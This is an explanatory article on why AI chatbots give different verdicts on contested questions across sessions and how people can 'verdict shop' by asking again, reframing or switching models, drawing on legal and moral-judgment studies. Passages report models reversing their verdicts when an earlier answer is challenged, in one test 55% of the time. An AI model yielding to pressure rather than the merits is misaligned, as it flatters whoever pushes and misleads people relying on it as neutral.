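# How AI models' verdicts on contested questions change between sessions, and how asking again can be exploited

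## How a model's verdict can change between sessions

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If someone asks a model the same question twice, the two replies will usually differ in wording. On a contested question, one on which informed people disagree and there is no accepted answer to check against, the replies can also differ in their verdict, the conclusion about who is right or who is to blame. People ask models such questions in private quarrels and increasingly in legal work, and they can mistake a reply for the opinion of a neutral third party.

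Suppose a shop accepts returns "within 30 days". A customer posts a pair of headphones back on day 29, the parcel arrives on day 33, and the shop refuses the refund. The terms don't say whether the date of posting or arrival counts, and either reading is defensible. The customer types the facts into a chatbot, asks who is right, and gets a reply in the customer's favour. A shop employee sends the same chatbot the same message, word for word, and gets a reply in the shop's favour. Each side can now show the other a reply that supports its case, though neither lied to the chatbot or altered its reply.

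Both of them opened a new session, a conversation in which the model has no access to earlier ones. The model can give them different verdicts for several unrelated reasons.

### Drawing words from probabilities

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a piece of software called the decoder picks a token. That token joins the text, and the computation starts over on the longer text. The probability of token i, with score z_i, is

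exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, apply the formula to a toy refund case with only four possible continuations, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay fixed and only the temperature changes:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
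|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The decoder chooses by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and taking the option whose slice of that interval contains it. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.5 falls in the first slice, so the order is looked up, while a draw of 0.7 falls in the second and sends the case to a human.

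The model reaches a verdict on the headphones after hundreds of such draws, each conditional on the ones before. If an early sentence opens with the customer's conduct ("posted in good time"), the rest of the reply will tend to build on that, whereas opening with the purpose of a deadline may lead the model to favour the shop. This also applies to models that reason at length before answering because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the reasoning is itself a string of sampled tokens. For a given model, question and settings, there is some probability that a session ends in a verdict for the shop, and a reader can't tell what it is from a single reply.

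The size of the effect depends heavily on temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of graders (models that score or judge text), summarises earlier work in which repeating a question produced the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, lists 1.0 as the default in its code documentation. Lowering the temperature has also become harder. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the value 1.

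### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software normally picks the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw, so identical questions should get identical replies, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models, similarly warns that replies can vary even with the same seed (the number that fixes the pseudo-random draws), and that long replies vary more than short ones.

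Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In an example from the forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Computing a model's scores takes an enormous number of additions, so changing their order can change the scores' last digits.

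In September 2025, Horace He and collaborators at the company Thinking Machines offered an explanation, on the company's research blog *Connectionism*, for why the order can change when the question and the machine stay the same. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up and adds its sums. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the article that gives the main cause as "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". He and his collaborators argued against a common explanation, that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable sequence. If they are right, a customer's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

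Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's top token. They ran a small open model through 32,640 next-token decisions, processing each text twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs matched at every step. Batching changed the top token at 62 steps (0.19%). At all 62, the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of steps overall.

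If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token reply would contain at least one changed token about 43% of the time, and everything after that token could differ. In a separate experiment on school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the generated texts differed somewhere between solo and batched runs that didn't use the remedy they were testing. A changed word probably doesn't change the verdict on most questions, which would fit the 95% figure for temperature 0, but it may do so on questions that the model treats as nearly balanced.

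Different servers add to this variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that successive requests are likely to reach different processors. Over two weeks, they repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" and found that the probabilities of the reply's first word fluctuated around their averages. Nobody outside the company can tell which cause affected a commercial model in a given case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) concede this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* about the models they tested at temperature 0. Engineers can make the arithmetic independent of the batch, but the model then runs somewhat slower.

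### Silent updates and memory

Sampling and batching can explain why two verdicts given a minute apart differ. If the customer asks in March and the shop asks in May, they may be using different models.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves and is not publicly disclosed. A system can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases. Of the seven companies in the paper's sample that run both a chatbot and an interface for programmers, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. Setting a seed or a temperature of 0 does not prevent silent updates, because these settings only control how answers are sampled from the model, and the company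 can still replace the model itself. Cohere, another developer, warns users that updates "under the hood" may invalidate a seed.

A model's behaviour can change without the model being replaced. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a company keeps the same model but changes how it delivers it, from product drift, in which the company replaces or removes the model behind a name. The user sees the same name in both cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router that sent each question to a faster or a more deliberate model depending on the question's type and complexity, with smaller models taking over once a user reached a usage limit. A customer who had reached the limit and a shop that had not could therefore have asked "GPT-5" the same question on the same afternoon and got answers from different models.

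Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Their test can detect a single step of further training and does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, so many of these changes may not have affected any verdict. Some updates do change behaviour in ways users would notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

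Memory features can change a model's input even when the question stays the same. In its release notes for July 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude's memory as a set of individual entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. If an entry records that the user manages a shop, or has complained about late refunds before, that text can become part of the input. The customer and the shop manager may then type the same question but give the model different information. Anyone who wants to measure how much a verdict varies when the input is identical has to switch memory off.

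### Measuring how far a verdict moves

Stability is the share of repeated runs on one question that return the most common verdict. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give the example of a question asked 20 times. If 14 replies favour one party and 6 favour the other, stability is 14/20, or 70%. With two possible verdicts, it cannot fall below 50%. They call a model unstable on a question if even one run disagrees with the rest. This standard is strict, but it can still miss instability. A model that favours one party in 5% of sessions will favour the other in all 20 runs about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and so look perfectly stable.

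The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from a reference verdict when someone asks again or changes the question. If the reference for the headphones is "customer" and 3 of 10 new runs favour the shop, the flip rate is 30%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses the most common verdict from three runs as its reference, which is fairly likely to be the model's usual answer. A reference from a single run would itself vary at random. With a 70/30 split, two single runs disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the model has not changed. Two studies of equally erratic models can report quite different flip rates just because they chose their references differently.

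Where more than two verdicts are possible, stability discards information, since it counts only the winner. Normalised entropy measures the whole spread. In the form that van Nuenen and Sachdeva use,

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ p_k log p_k

where K is the number of possible verdicts and p_k is the share of runs that returned verdict k. It is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs divide evenly over all K. Take five possible verdicts, as in their study of moral disputes. Twenty runs that split 14 to 6 between two of the verdicts have an entropy of 0.38. Twenty runs that split 14, 2, 2, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.63, and stability is 70% in both cases. The scale shifts with K, though: the 14 to 6 split scores 0.88 if only two verdicts were on offer, so entropies from differently designed studies are not directly comparable.

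### What repeated tries achieve

Resampling means asking the same model the identical question again to get a new answer. The shop is verdict shopping if it resamples until it gets a favourable verdict and then shows only that one.

Let p be the chance that one session favours the shop. A try fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one favourable verdict is therefore

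1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The expected number of tries until the first success, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, because the shop must make one try and with probability 1 − p is then back where it began. This gives N = 1/p, so for p = 0.3 the shop needs 3.3 tries on average, which takes a few minutes.

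| Chance per session | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The customer can do the same, with better odds. If every session ends in a verdict for one side or the other, the customer has a 70% chance of a favourable verdict in each session and a 99.8% chance of at least one in five sessions. If both sides ask five times, the probability that each gets at least one favourable verdict is again about 83%. Both replies would be genuine, unedited, and from the same model on the same facts.

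Suppose a mediator then sees only the shop's reply and tries to infer which way the model leans. If the shop asked once, a favourable reply is 2.3 times as likely from a model that favours shops in 70% of sessions as from one that does so in 30%. If the shop allowed itself five tries, the probabilities of getting at least one favourable reply are 99.8% and 83%, and the ratio drops to 1.2. The reply is then very weak evidence of the model's leaning, and the mediator can't tell from its text how many tries the shop allowed itself.

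The formula assumes that each try is independent. This is nearly true of fresh random draws from an unchanged model, but it may not be true of repeats at temperature 0. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching shifts the calculation among only a small set of alternative paths. For a fixed batch shape the arithmetic repeats exactly, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. Five tries that all follow the same path are equivalent to one try, so the formula can overstate what asking repeatedly achieves at temperature 0.

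A subtler error is to put an average into the formula. Researchers often report one figure for a whole set of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports, for example, that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found GPT versions from 2023 disagreed with themselves in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. Suppose p, the chance that a single try favours the side that keeps asking, is 0.3 for 10% of the questions and 0 for the rest. The average is 3%, and with that average the formula predicts that five tries will succeed on 14.1% of questions. The true figure is 8.3%, because five tries succeed on 83% of the first group and none of the rest.

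The gap widens with more tries. At 50 tries, the averaged calculation predicts success on 78% of questions, while the true figure cannot exceed 10%. Using the average therefore overstates the risk for a randomly chosen question but badly understates it for close ones. Someone told that verdicts flip 3% of the time would not expect an 83% success rate on the headphones question. People who keep asking until they get the verdict they want presumably have close disputes more often than chance would suggest. The correct calculation requires a study to report results for each question, not just the mean.

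### Reframing, switching models and arguing back

In practice, the customer and the shop would each describe the dispute from their own side, so opposite verdicts would not prove that the model's answers are random. Reframing means changing the wording, the narrator or the side of the story while the dispute stays the same. It changes p itself, whereas resampling draws again from the same p. A model that tends to agree with whoever tells the story has a bias, a lean in one direction, and would show it even if repeated runs of the same text always gave the same verdict. Noise is the unwanted variation in verdicts when the text is exactly the same (researchers on human judgment divide it further).

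To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to repeat the unchanged question first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with four models and found that between 4% and 13% of verdicts changed with no edit, depending on the model. If verdicts change at a similar rate after a story is edited, that isn't evidence that the edit had an effect. They also cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who gave models opposing framings of everyday moral disputes. The models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases, where the customer and the shop could each get the verdict they want on the first try.

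Each model has its own p. If three models favour the shop with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 30%, asking each one once produces at least one verdict for the shop 40% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7). Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found only weak correlations, between 0.12 and 0.18, in how stable three models were on the same legal questions. A dispute that one chatbot always decides the same way may therefore get almost evenly split verdicts from another, so someone who doesn't get the verdict they want from the first has some reason to try a second.

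Arguing back happens inside one conversation. The shop replies that the parcel was plainly late, and the model's next answer is based on both its earlier verdict and the objection. These tries are not independent, so the formula does not apply, and the model may change its verdict because the argument is good or only because it was pressed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point to several benchmarks in which models reverse their answers when challenged and rebutted. Anyone who reads the full transcript can at least see that the shop pushed. A shop that resampled can hand over the complete transcript of one session, with the question worded fairly and the reply uncut, without revealing the four sessions that went the other way.

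## Five hundred split appeals put to models twenty times each

The 70/30 split in the headphones dispute was an assumption. In January 2025 Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published measurements from real disputes. They took 500 cases that had divided a panel of US appeal judges and sent each case to three leading models, 20 times per model, in identical words. Depending on the model, between a tenth and a half of the cases got at least one verdict for each side.

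### Turning court opinions into questions

The federal Courts of Appeals sit one level below the US Supreme Court and usually hear cases in panels of three judges. When one judge dissents, the published decision contains two reasoned opinions with opposite results, so a 2–1 vote is a fair sign that the question was contested. The researchers excluded decisions under 10,000 characters, which tend to be about simple procedural points, and those over 50,000, which are hard to condense. They also excluded lawsuits based on state law, because it can vary by state.

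They then had o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, reduce each case to five paragraphs, three giving the facts and two giving the best arguments for each side. They told it to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at who had won. It also changed the names of people and companies, since the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training and might have recalled the outcome. The finished questions averaged 665 words.

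One of them came from a 1994 case in Colorado. The state had stopped releasing records of people charged with traffic and alcohol offences to anyone who planned to use them for direct advertising. Two law partners and the director of a treatment programme said this violated their freedom of speech, while the state cited the privacy of people whom no court had convicted. The question ended by asking the model to think step by step and decide which party should prevail. Because the replies were long, the researchers sent a second message asking for a single name.

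### How often both sides won

For the main test they set the temperature to 0 and chose the other settings to make the replies as repeatable as possible. They could not do this with o1, which runs only at temperature 1. Because o1 was also expensive, they gave it 50 of the questions, spread evenly over the range of stability they had seen in GPT-4o.

| Model | Questions | Temperature | Share with at least one verdict for each side |
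|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 500 | 0 | 10.6% |
| o1 | 50 | 1 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 500 | 0 | 50.4% |

The o1 figure has a margin of error of 12 points, but o1 was probably steadier than GPT-4o despite its higher temperature. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that longer reasoning may lead to the same conclusion more often, but they could not test this on a closed model.

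On the Colorado question, GPT-4o's 20 verdicts split 12 to 8, Claude's 11 to 9 and Gemini's 10 to 10. Courts allow a restriction on commercial speech only if it goes no further than necessary, and that standard is vague. Replies favoured the state over the advertisers when they found that the restriction met it. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The replies gave different weight to the same arguments.

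This makes verdict shopping hard to catch by reading closely. A lawyer who checks the chosen reply for mistakes may find none, and the discarded reply may have had none either. The paper compares the models to a Virginia judge who lost office for settling a case with a coin toss, but unlike a coin toss, a model also gives a competent argument for whichever side it picks.

The researchers also compared the verdicts with the courts' decisions. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 52.9% and Gemini 46.4%. They give margins of about one point and conclude that the first two beat chance while Gemini did worse than chance. But they calculated those margins as if all 10,000 replies were independent, when the replies are 20 repeats of 500 questions and most repeats agree. Counting questions instead of replies widens the margin to roughly four points, which leaves none of the three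 clearly different from chance. Low scores are unsurprising on cases that split the judges. Still, Claude was far steadier than GPT-4o but no better at matching the courts, so steadier verdicts were not more accurate on these questions.

### What twenty calls can detect

Both verdicts appeared among the 20 replies to any question that was unstable by this definition, so either party could have obtained a favourable answer within 20 tries. GPT-4o was unstable on 215 of the 500 questions. If later calls behaved like the first 20, the side that won 8 of GPT-4o's verdicts on the Colorado question would need 2.5 tries on average, and would succeed within five tries 92% of the time. With a split of 19 to 1, the weaker side would need about 20 tries on average. GPT-4o and Gemini had disproportionately many questions with splits near 19 to 1. Claude did not, so although it was unstable on far fewer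 questions, a smaller share of them were unstable because of one stray reply.

Twenty calls also miss rare reversals. A verdict that appears in 2% of sessions has a 67% chance of not appearing in any of the twenty. Claude would therefore probably give a different verdict on some of the 447 questions where it was unanimous if a user kept asking. At 2% per session, getting that verdict takes 50 calls on average, which a short program can make unattended.

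Running the models at temperature 0 may also hide some reversals, because the repeats may not be independent. Chatbots usually use ordinary random sampling, so their users would probably see more reversals than the table reports.

### Hard cases and short summaries

The researchers picked these appeals because they were hard, so the results may not hold for easier cases. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an experiment with an easier case, designed to have one correct answer. A woman injured in a car crash sues the friend who was driving. Her pain, scarring and similar losses come to $750,000, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't. The model has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must use the law of the place where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court should, according to the case's designers, use the law of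 the state where both people lived.

The experiment used eight versions of the case, varying the court, the place of the accident and which of the two people seemed more sympathetic. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-5 at temperature 1. They supplied the findings of fact, both sides' written arguments and the full text of the authorities cited. GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same. So the rates from the split appeals don't carry over to every legal question.

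Older models did worse on the same papers. GPT-4o gave the designers' answer 90% of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, so its 50% score did not come from guessing. It seems to have applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's own rule. Asking again would not have helped a party who disliked its answer, even where the answer was wrong.

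Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the South Dakota version has only one defensible answer. Courts there look for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which they think could reasonably be the state where the accident happened. GPT-5 chose the shared home state all 100 times. A model can therefore give the same answer every time to a question that the law leaves open, so 100 identical replies don't prove that the matter is settled.

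The summaries may have affected how stable the verdicts were. The appeal judges had full briefs and a record, while the models had about 665 words. Telling o1 to make both sides equally strong may have balanced lopsided arguments, making verdicts less stable than they would have been with the real papers. Some summaries may also have accidentally favored one side, which would make verdicts more stable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer this as one explanation for why any two of the three models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, far more often than they agreed with the courts. Their other explanation is that the models had similar training.

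The accident case can't show which effect was larger, because it differs from the appeals in both difficulty and amount of material. The loss of the record seriously limits the study's relevance to a court that gives a model the whole file. It matters less for private quarrels, since people tend to type a few paragraphs when they consult a chatbot about one.

### Newer models on split appeals

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and o1 all date from 2024 and are several generations old. The closest follow-up is Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). They used 15 split appeals, five from the same American dataset and the rest from England and Wales and from Ireland, and had o1 summarise the new ones in the same way. In one test they gave each model only the facts and the central legal question, and recorded how often it returned its usual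 verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 95% to 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 89% to 93%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89% to 92%. The higher figure for each model came from the setting that allowed more reasoning. Two small models were less consistent, with GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning at 72% and Magistral Small at 71%.

These figures are average stability, so they can't be compared directly with the 10.6% and 50.4% in the table, which count questions with any disagreement. Claude 3.5 was unanimous on 89.4% of its questions, and stability on the others can't have been below 50%, so its average was at least 94.7%. Its successor's 95% to 97% is therefore not a clear improvement. For GPT-4o, the same reasoning gives an average between 78.5% and 97.9%, a range too wide to show whether GPT-5.1 is better. The newer models answered the accident case perfectly, but there is little evidence that they are steadier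 on split appeals.

Suttle and Lillis also had models write arguments for both sides, showed the deciding model one argument for each party, and then swapped the order of the parties. The swap changed the verdict in 11% to 18% of trials for the large commercial models and in 58% for GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning. Part of this is ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its higher reasoning setting, gave its less common verdict 8% of the time, so two runs of an unchanged question could disagree up to 15% of the time, and the 11% change after the swap may not be an effect of order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher setting, gave its less common verdict in 3% of runs, so two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time, yet the swap changed 18% of its verdicts. The comparison is imperfect because the repeated runs contained no arguments, but whoever writes the question may well gain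 something by choosing which side comes first.

The quality of the argument mattered too. The most persuasive of four argument-writing models won between 63% and just over 90% of trials against the least persuasive, depending on which model decided, even though each wrote for both sides.

Claude's verdicts were steady when the same question was repeated, but a shop that argued against a verdict might still have got Claude to change it. In another test, the researchers showed each model its own earlier verdict followed by an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the higher reasoning setting, changed its verdict in 55% of trials. When it saw the opposing argument without its earlier reply, it gave a different verdict in only 11%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 10% and 7%.

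*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply written rules to Korean customer-support conversations and repeated each request three times. It reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all repeats match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more recent model, scored 0.97, and the weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 0.74. These rules probably leave less room for argument than a split appeal does, and three repeats would miss most rare reversals.

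### When the reasons have to match as well

*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) summarises its author's study of 12,000 runs, which produced much lower figures. The author gave legal tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, ran each task 1,000 times, and chose settings meant to keep the output as consistent as possible.

| Kind of task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
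|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Legal analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

Each range runs from the least to the most consistent of the four models. The 17% isn't comparable with Claude 3.5's 10.6% or GPT-4o's 43%, because the author counted two replies as consistent only if both the outcome and the reasoning matched. A model could therefore score 17% while picking the same winner every time. Suppose one reply favours the headphones customer because posting the parcel counts as returning it, and another because an unclear term should count against the shop that wrote it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would count these as identical verdicts, but under the stricter measure they would be inconsistent.

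The complex tasks also had more and longer parts. If every part of a reply has to match, a reply with five parts that each match 90% of the time will match only 59% of the time (0.9^5). This may explain some of the gap between the two columns, so the author advises lawyers to put one task in each prompt.

The 12,000 runs cover at most a dozen tasks, at 1,000 runs each, so the percentages depend heavily on which tasks the author picked. The appeals study has many questions and few repeats, which makes it the better guide to how common instability is. The 12,000 runs are more useful for examining the reasons and authorities behind a verdict, which verdict counts leave out. A lawyer often needs an argument or a supporting case more than a conclusion, and if these change from run to run, the lawyer can resample for them too, even when the verdict stays the same.

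### Switching to another model

A party who keeps getting the same unwelcome verdict from one model can try another. Only 24 of the 500 split appeals were unstable for all three models, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, and many of the others were unstable for just one. Single replies from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 named different winners 21% of the time, and Gemini's replies differed from those of the other two 28% and 30% of the time. Claude was unstable on so few questions that two of its replies to the same question can have disagreed at most 6% of the time on average. Someone unhappy with Claude's verdict was therefore more than three times as likely to get the opposite one by asking GPT-4o as by asking Claude again.

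The Korean support conversations gave a similar result. Five of the six models had a kappa of 0.85 or more across their own repeats, but the average kappa between models from different companies was 0.55 with the rules written in Korean and 0.71 with the rules in English. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* concludes that variation between runs explains some but not most of the disagreement among models.

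The widest gap appears in business advice. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five systems on what lawyers call efficient breach. Suppose a supplier has promised goods to one buyer, and a second buyer offers so much more that the supplier could compensate the first in full and still make more money. Some legal scholars treat a contract as a choice between performing and paying damages, so they see nothing wrong with breaking it here. Others treat it as a promise, which people should not break on purpose just because they can afford the damages.

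On identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Rizner, in a summary also titled *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports that all the models correctly calculated the offer at which breach becomes profitable, about $2,001. He suggests that the difference may instead lie in the norms their developers built in.

A manager who wants written support for breaking a contract would need about 26 tries on average with Claude Opus 4.1, if its 3.9% rate of recommending breach applied equally to every scenario. If those recommendations all came from certain scenarios, no number of tries would help with the rest. One message to GPT-5 would be enough in either case. The buyer on the other side could ask Claude and would nearly always get advice to keep the promise. Both parties could therefore get the answer they wanted on the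 first or second try by choosing the right model, even though either model would look almost perfectly stable if tested by repeating the question.

Small additions to the prompt also shifted the advice. When the contract set a sum payable for non-performance, the models recommended breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average and by 19.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An instruction to act as the client's attorney raised the rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 stayed at 100%.

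Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, proposes that parties who expect to rely on AI advice name a "model of record" in advance. Neither side could then switch models after an answer it disliked. The parties would also have to agree on the prompt, because otherwise either side could add or omit the attorney instruction depending on how it shifted the chosen model's answers.

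## A federal judge asks three chatbots for the meaning of a phrase

In August 2024, while helping to decide a case, Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, tested how much chatbots' answers vary. Like many American judges, he tries to read legal texts by their ordinary meaning, as an average English speaker would understand them, and he wanted to know whether chatbots could help him find it. When one chatbot worded its answer differently the second time he asked, he put the same question to three chatbots ten times each and published all 30 replies.

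### A gun and a cashier

The case was *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2024. Joseph Deleon asked for cigarettes in a convenience store, handed over $10 and, when the cashier opened the register, pulled out a gun. He left about a minute later with the cash and $40 worth of stamps, and nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines raise the penalty level for a robbery if anyone "was physically restrained" to help carry it out. Deleon argued that pointing a gun at someone is not physical restraint.

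Courts disagree about this. By one count in the Eleventh Circuit opinions, at least five other federal appeals courts require some bodily restraint, while four others accept that a robber can restrain someone with a gun alone. All three judges on the panel thought the phrase didn't fit what Deleon had done, but their court's earlier decisions bound them to uphold the increase.

Newsom wrote separately to add evidence about the phrase. Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrain" separately, but he knew of none that defines the phrase. So he asked the free version of ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" It replied that the phrase refers to limiting someone's movement with physical force or a device such as handcuffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave much the same definition. Then he asked Claude again and got a shorter reply, with fewer examples and a different ending.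 Newsom wrote that the variation "rocked me back on my heels a little bit", though the substance hadn't changed.

Newsom had asked the second time in the same conversation, so Claude's input included its own first answer. He disclosed this in a footnote, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times each, opening a new chat for every query. The replies differed in length, layout and choice of examples. Newsom found a "common core" in all of them, the idea that physical restraint requires tangible force, applied through bodily contact or a device. This matched what the dictionaries suggested and supported the reading that would have helped Deleon.

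Newsom then argued that the variation counts in the models' favour. The ideal way to find an ordinary meaning would be to ask every speaker of American English. Their answers would differ in wording but overlap, and the overlap would be the ordinary meaning. A model trained on what people write should also vary a little around a common core. He proposed chatbots only as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools, and said he was happy to be "shouted down".

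### Thirty definitions and no verdict

Newsom had used the models like a dictionary, asking only for a definition. He acknowledged that other researchers had asked models to apply a phrase to the facts and decide the case. The 30 replies he received therefore can't show whether the models would have given stable verdicts on Deleon's robbery.

None of the 30 replies mentions a gun or a threat. Deleon's lawyer could use them to argue that restraint requires contact or a barrier. A prosecutor could point out that all ten Gemini replies describe "another person or object" restricting the victim's movement, and that a gun is an object. The reply closest to the dispute came from an extra query that a law clerk ran at temperature 0. It contrasted physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics", but it didn't mention weapons either.

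Newsom could fairly treat the differences among the definitions as marginal because Deleon hadn't blocked anyone's way. If he had, they could have mattered. Two of the courts that take the broader view upheld longer sentences for robbers who had pointed or waved guns and also blocked a victim's path or the doors. Four of Claude's ten replies list blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint. The other six don't, though three of them mention objects or barriers that stop movement. Either side in such a case could find a helpful definition among the ten.

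In an earlier case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), one question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, then asked it whether installing the trampoline counted, and it said yes. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein put the same two questions to ChatGPT-3.5 in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). It gave a similar definition but answered that installing the trampoline was not landscaping.

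They then worked out how the wording of the first answer affected the second. If the definition's list of examples ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. If the definition contained the words "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude it. A judge comparing these definitions would have found a common core, but the verdict depended on which phrase the model randomly produced. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may not have this weakness, but the example shows why checking that definitions agree can't replace checking the verdicts themselves.

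### One speaker asked ten times

Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whom Grimmelmann and colleagues quote, have a different objection to the survey argument, which is that a model's varying replies resemble those of "a single person who is repeatedly asked the same question". Suppose 60% of speakers think that a pointed gun physically restrains a cashier, 40% think it doesn't, and nobody ever changes their mind. Ten speakers picked at random will almost always disagree among themselves, but one speaker asked ten times will give the same answer every time, and the nine repeats add no information about anyone else. If Lee and Egbert are right, the 30 replies Newsom collected should count as only three respondents.

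A model first learns by predicting text from a vast number of writers. If it does this well, the text it generates should have roughly the same statistical properties as theirs, so ten replies from it might be a little like replies from ten writers. But companies then train their chatbots further to answer questions in a particular manner. The effect is visible in Newsom's appendix, where Gemini's replies, like Claude's, are more alike than ten strangers' would be. Gemini opened all ten with the same 19-word sentence, and Claude began every reply with the same phrase and ended every one by offering to elaborate.

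*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less. On 19 of the questions, they also leaned measurably to one side of the human answers. The lean was usually moderate, but on a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. A typical model answer may still be a fair guide to a typical human one, but a judge who relied on the models' close agreement would miss real disagreement among people and think a phrase more settled than it is.

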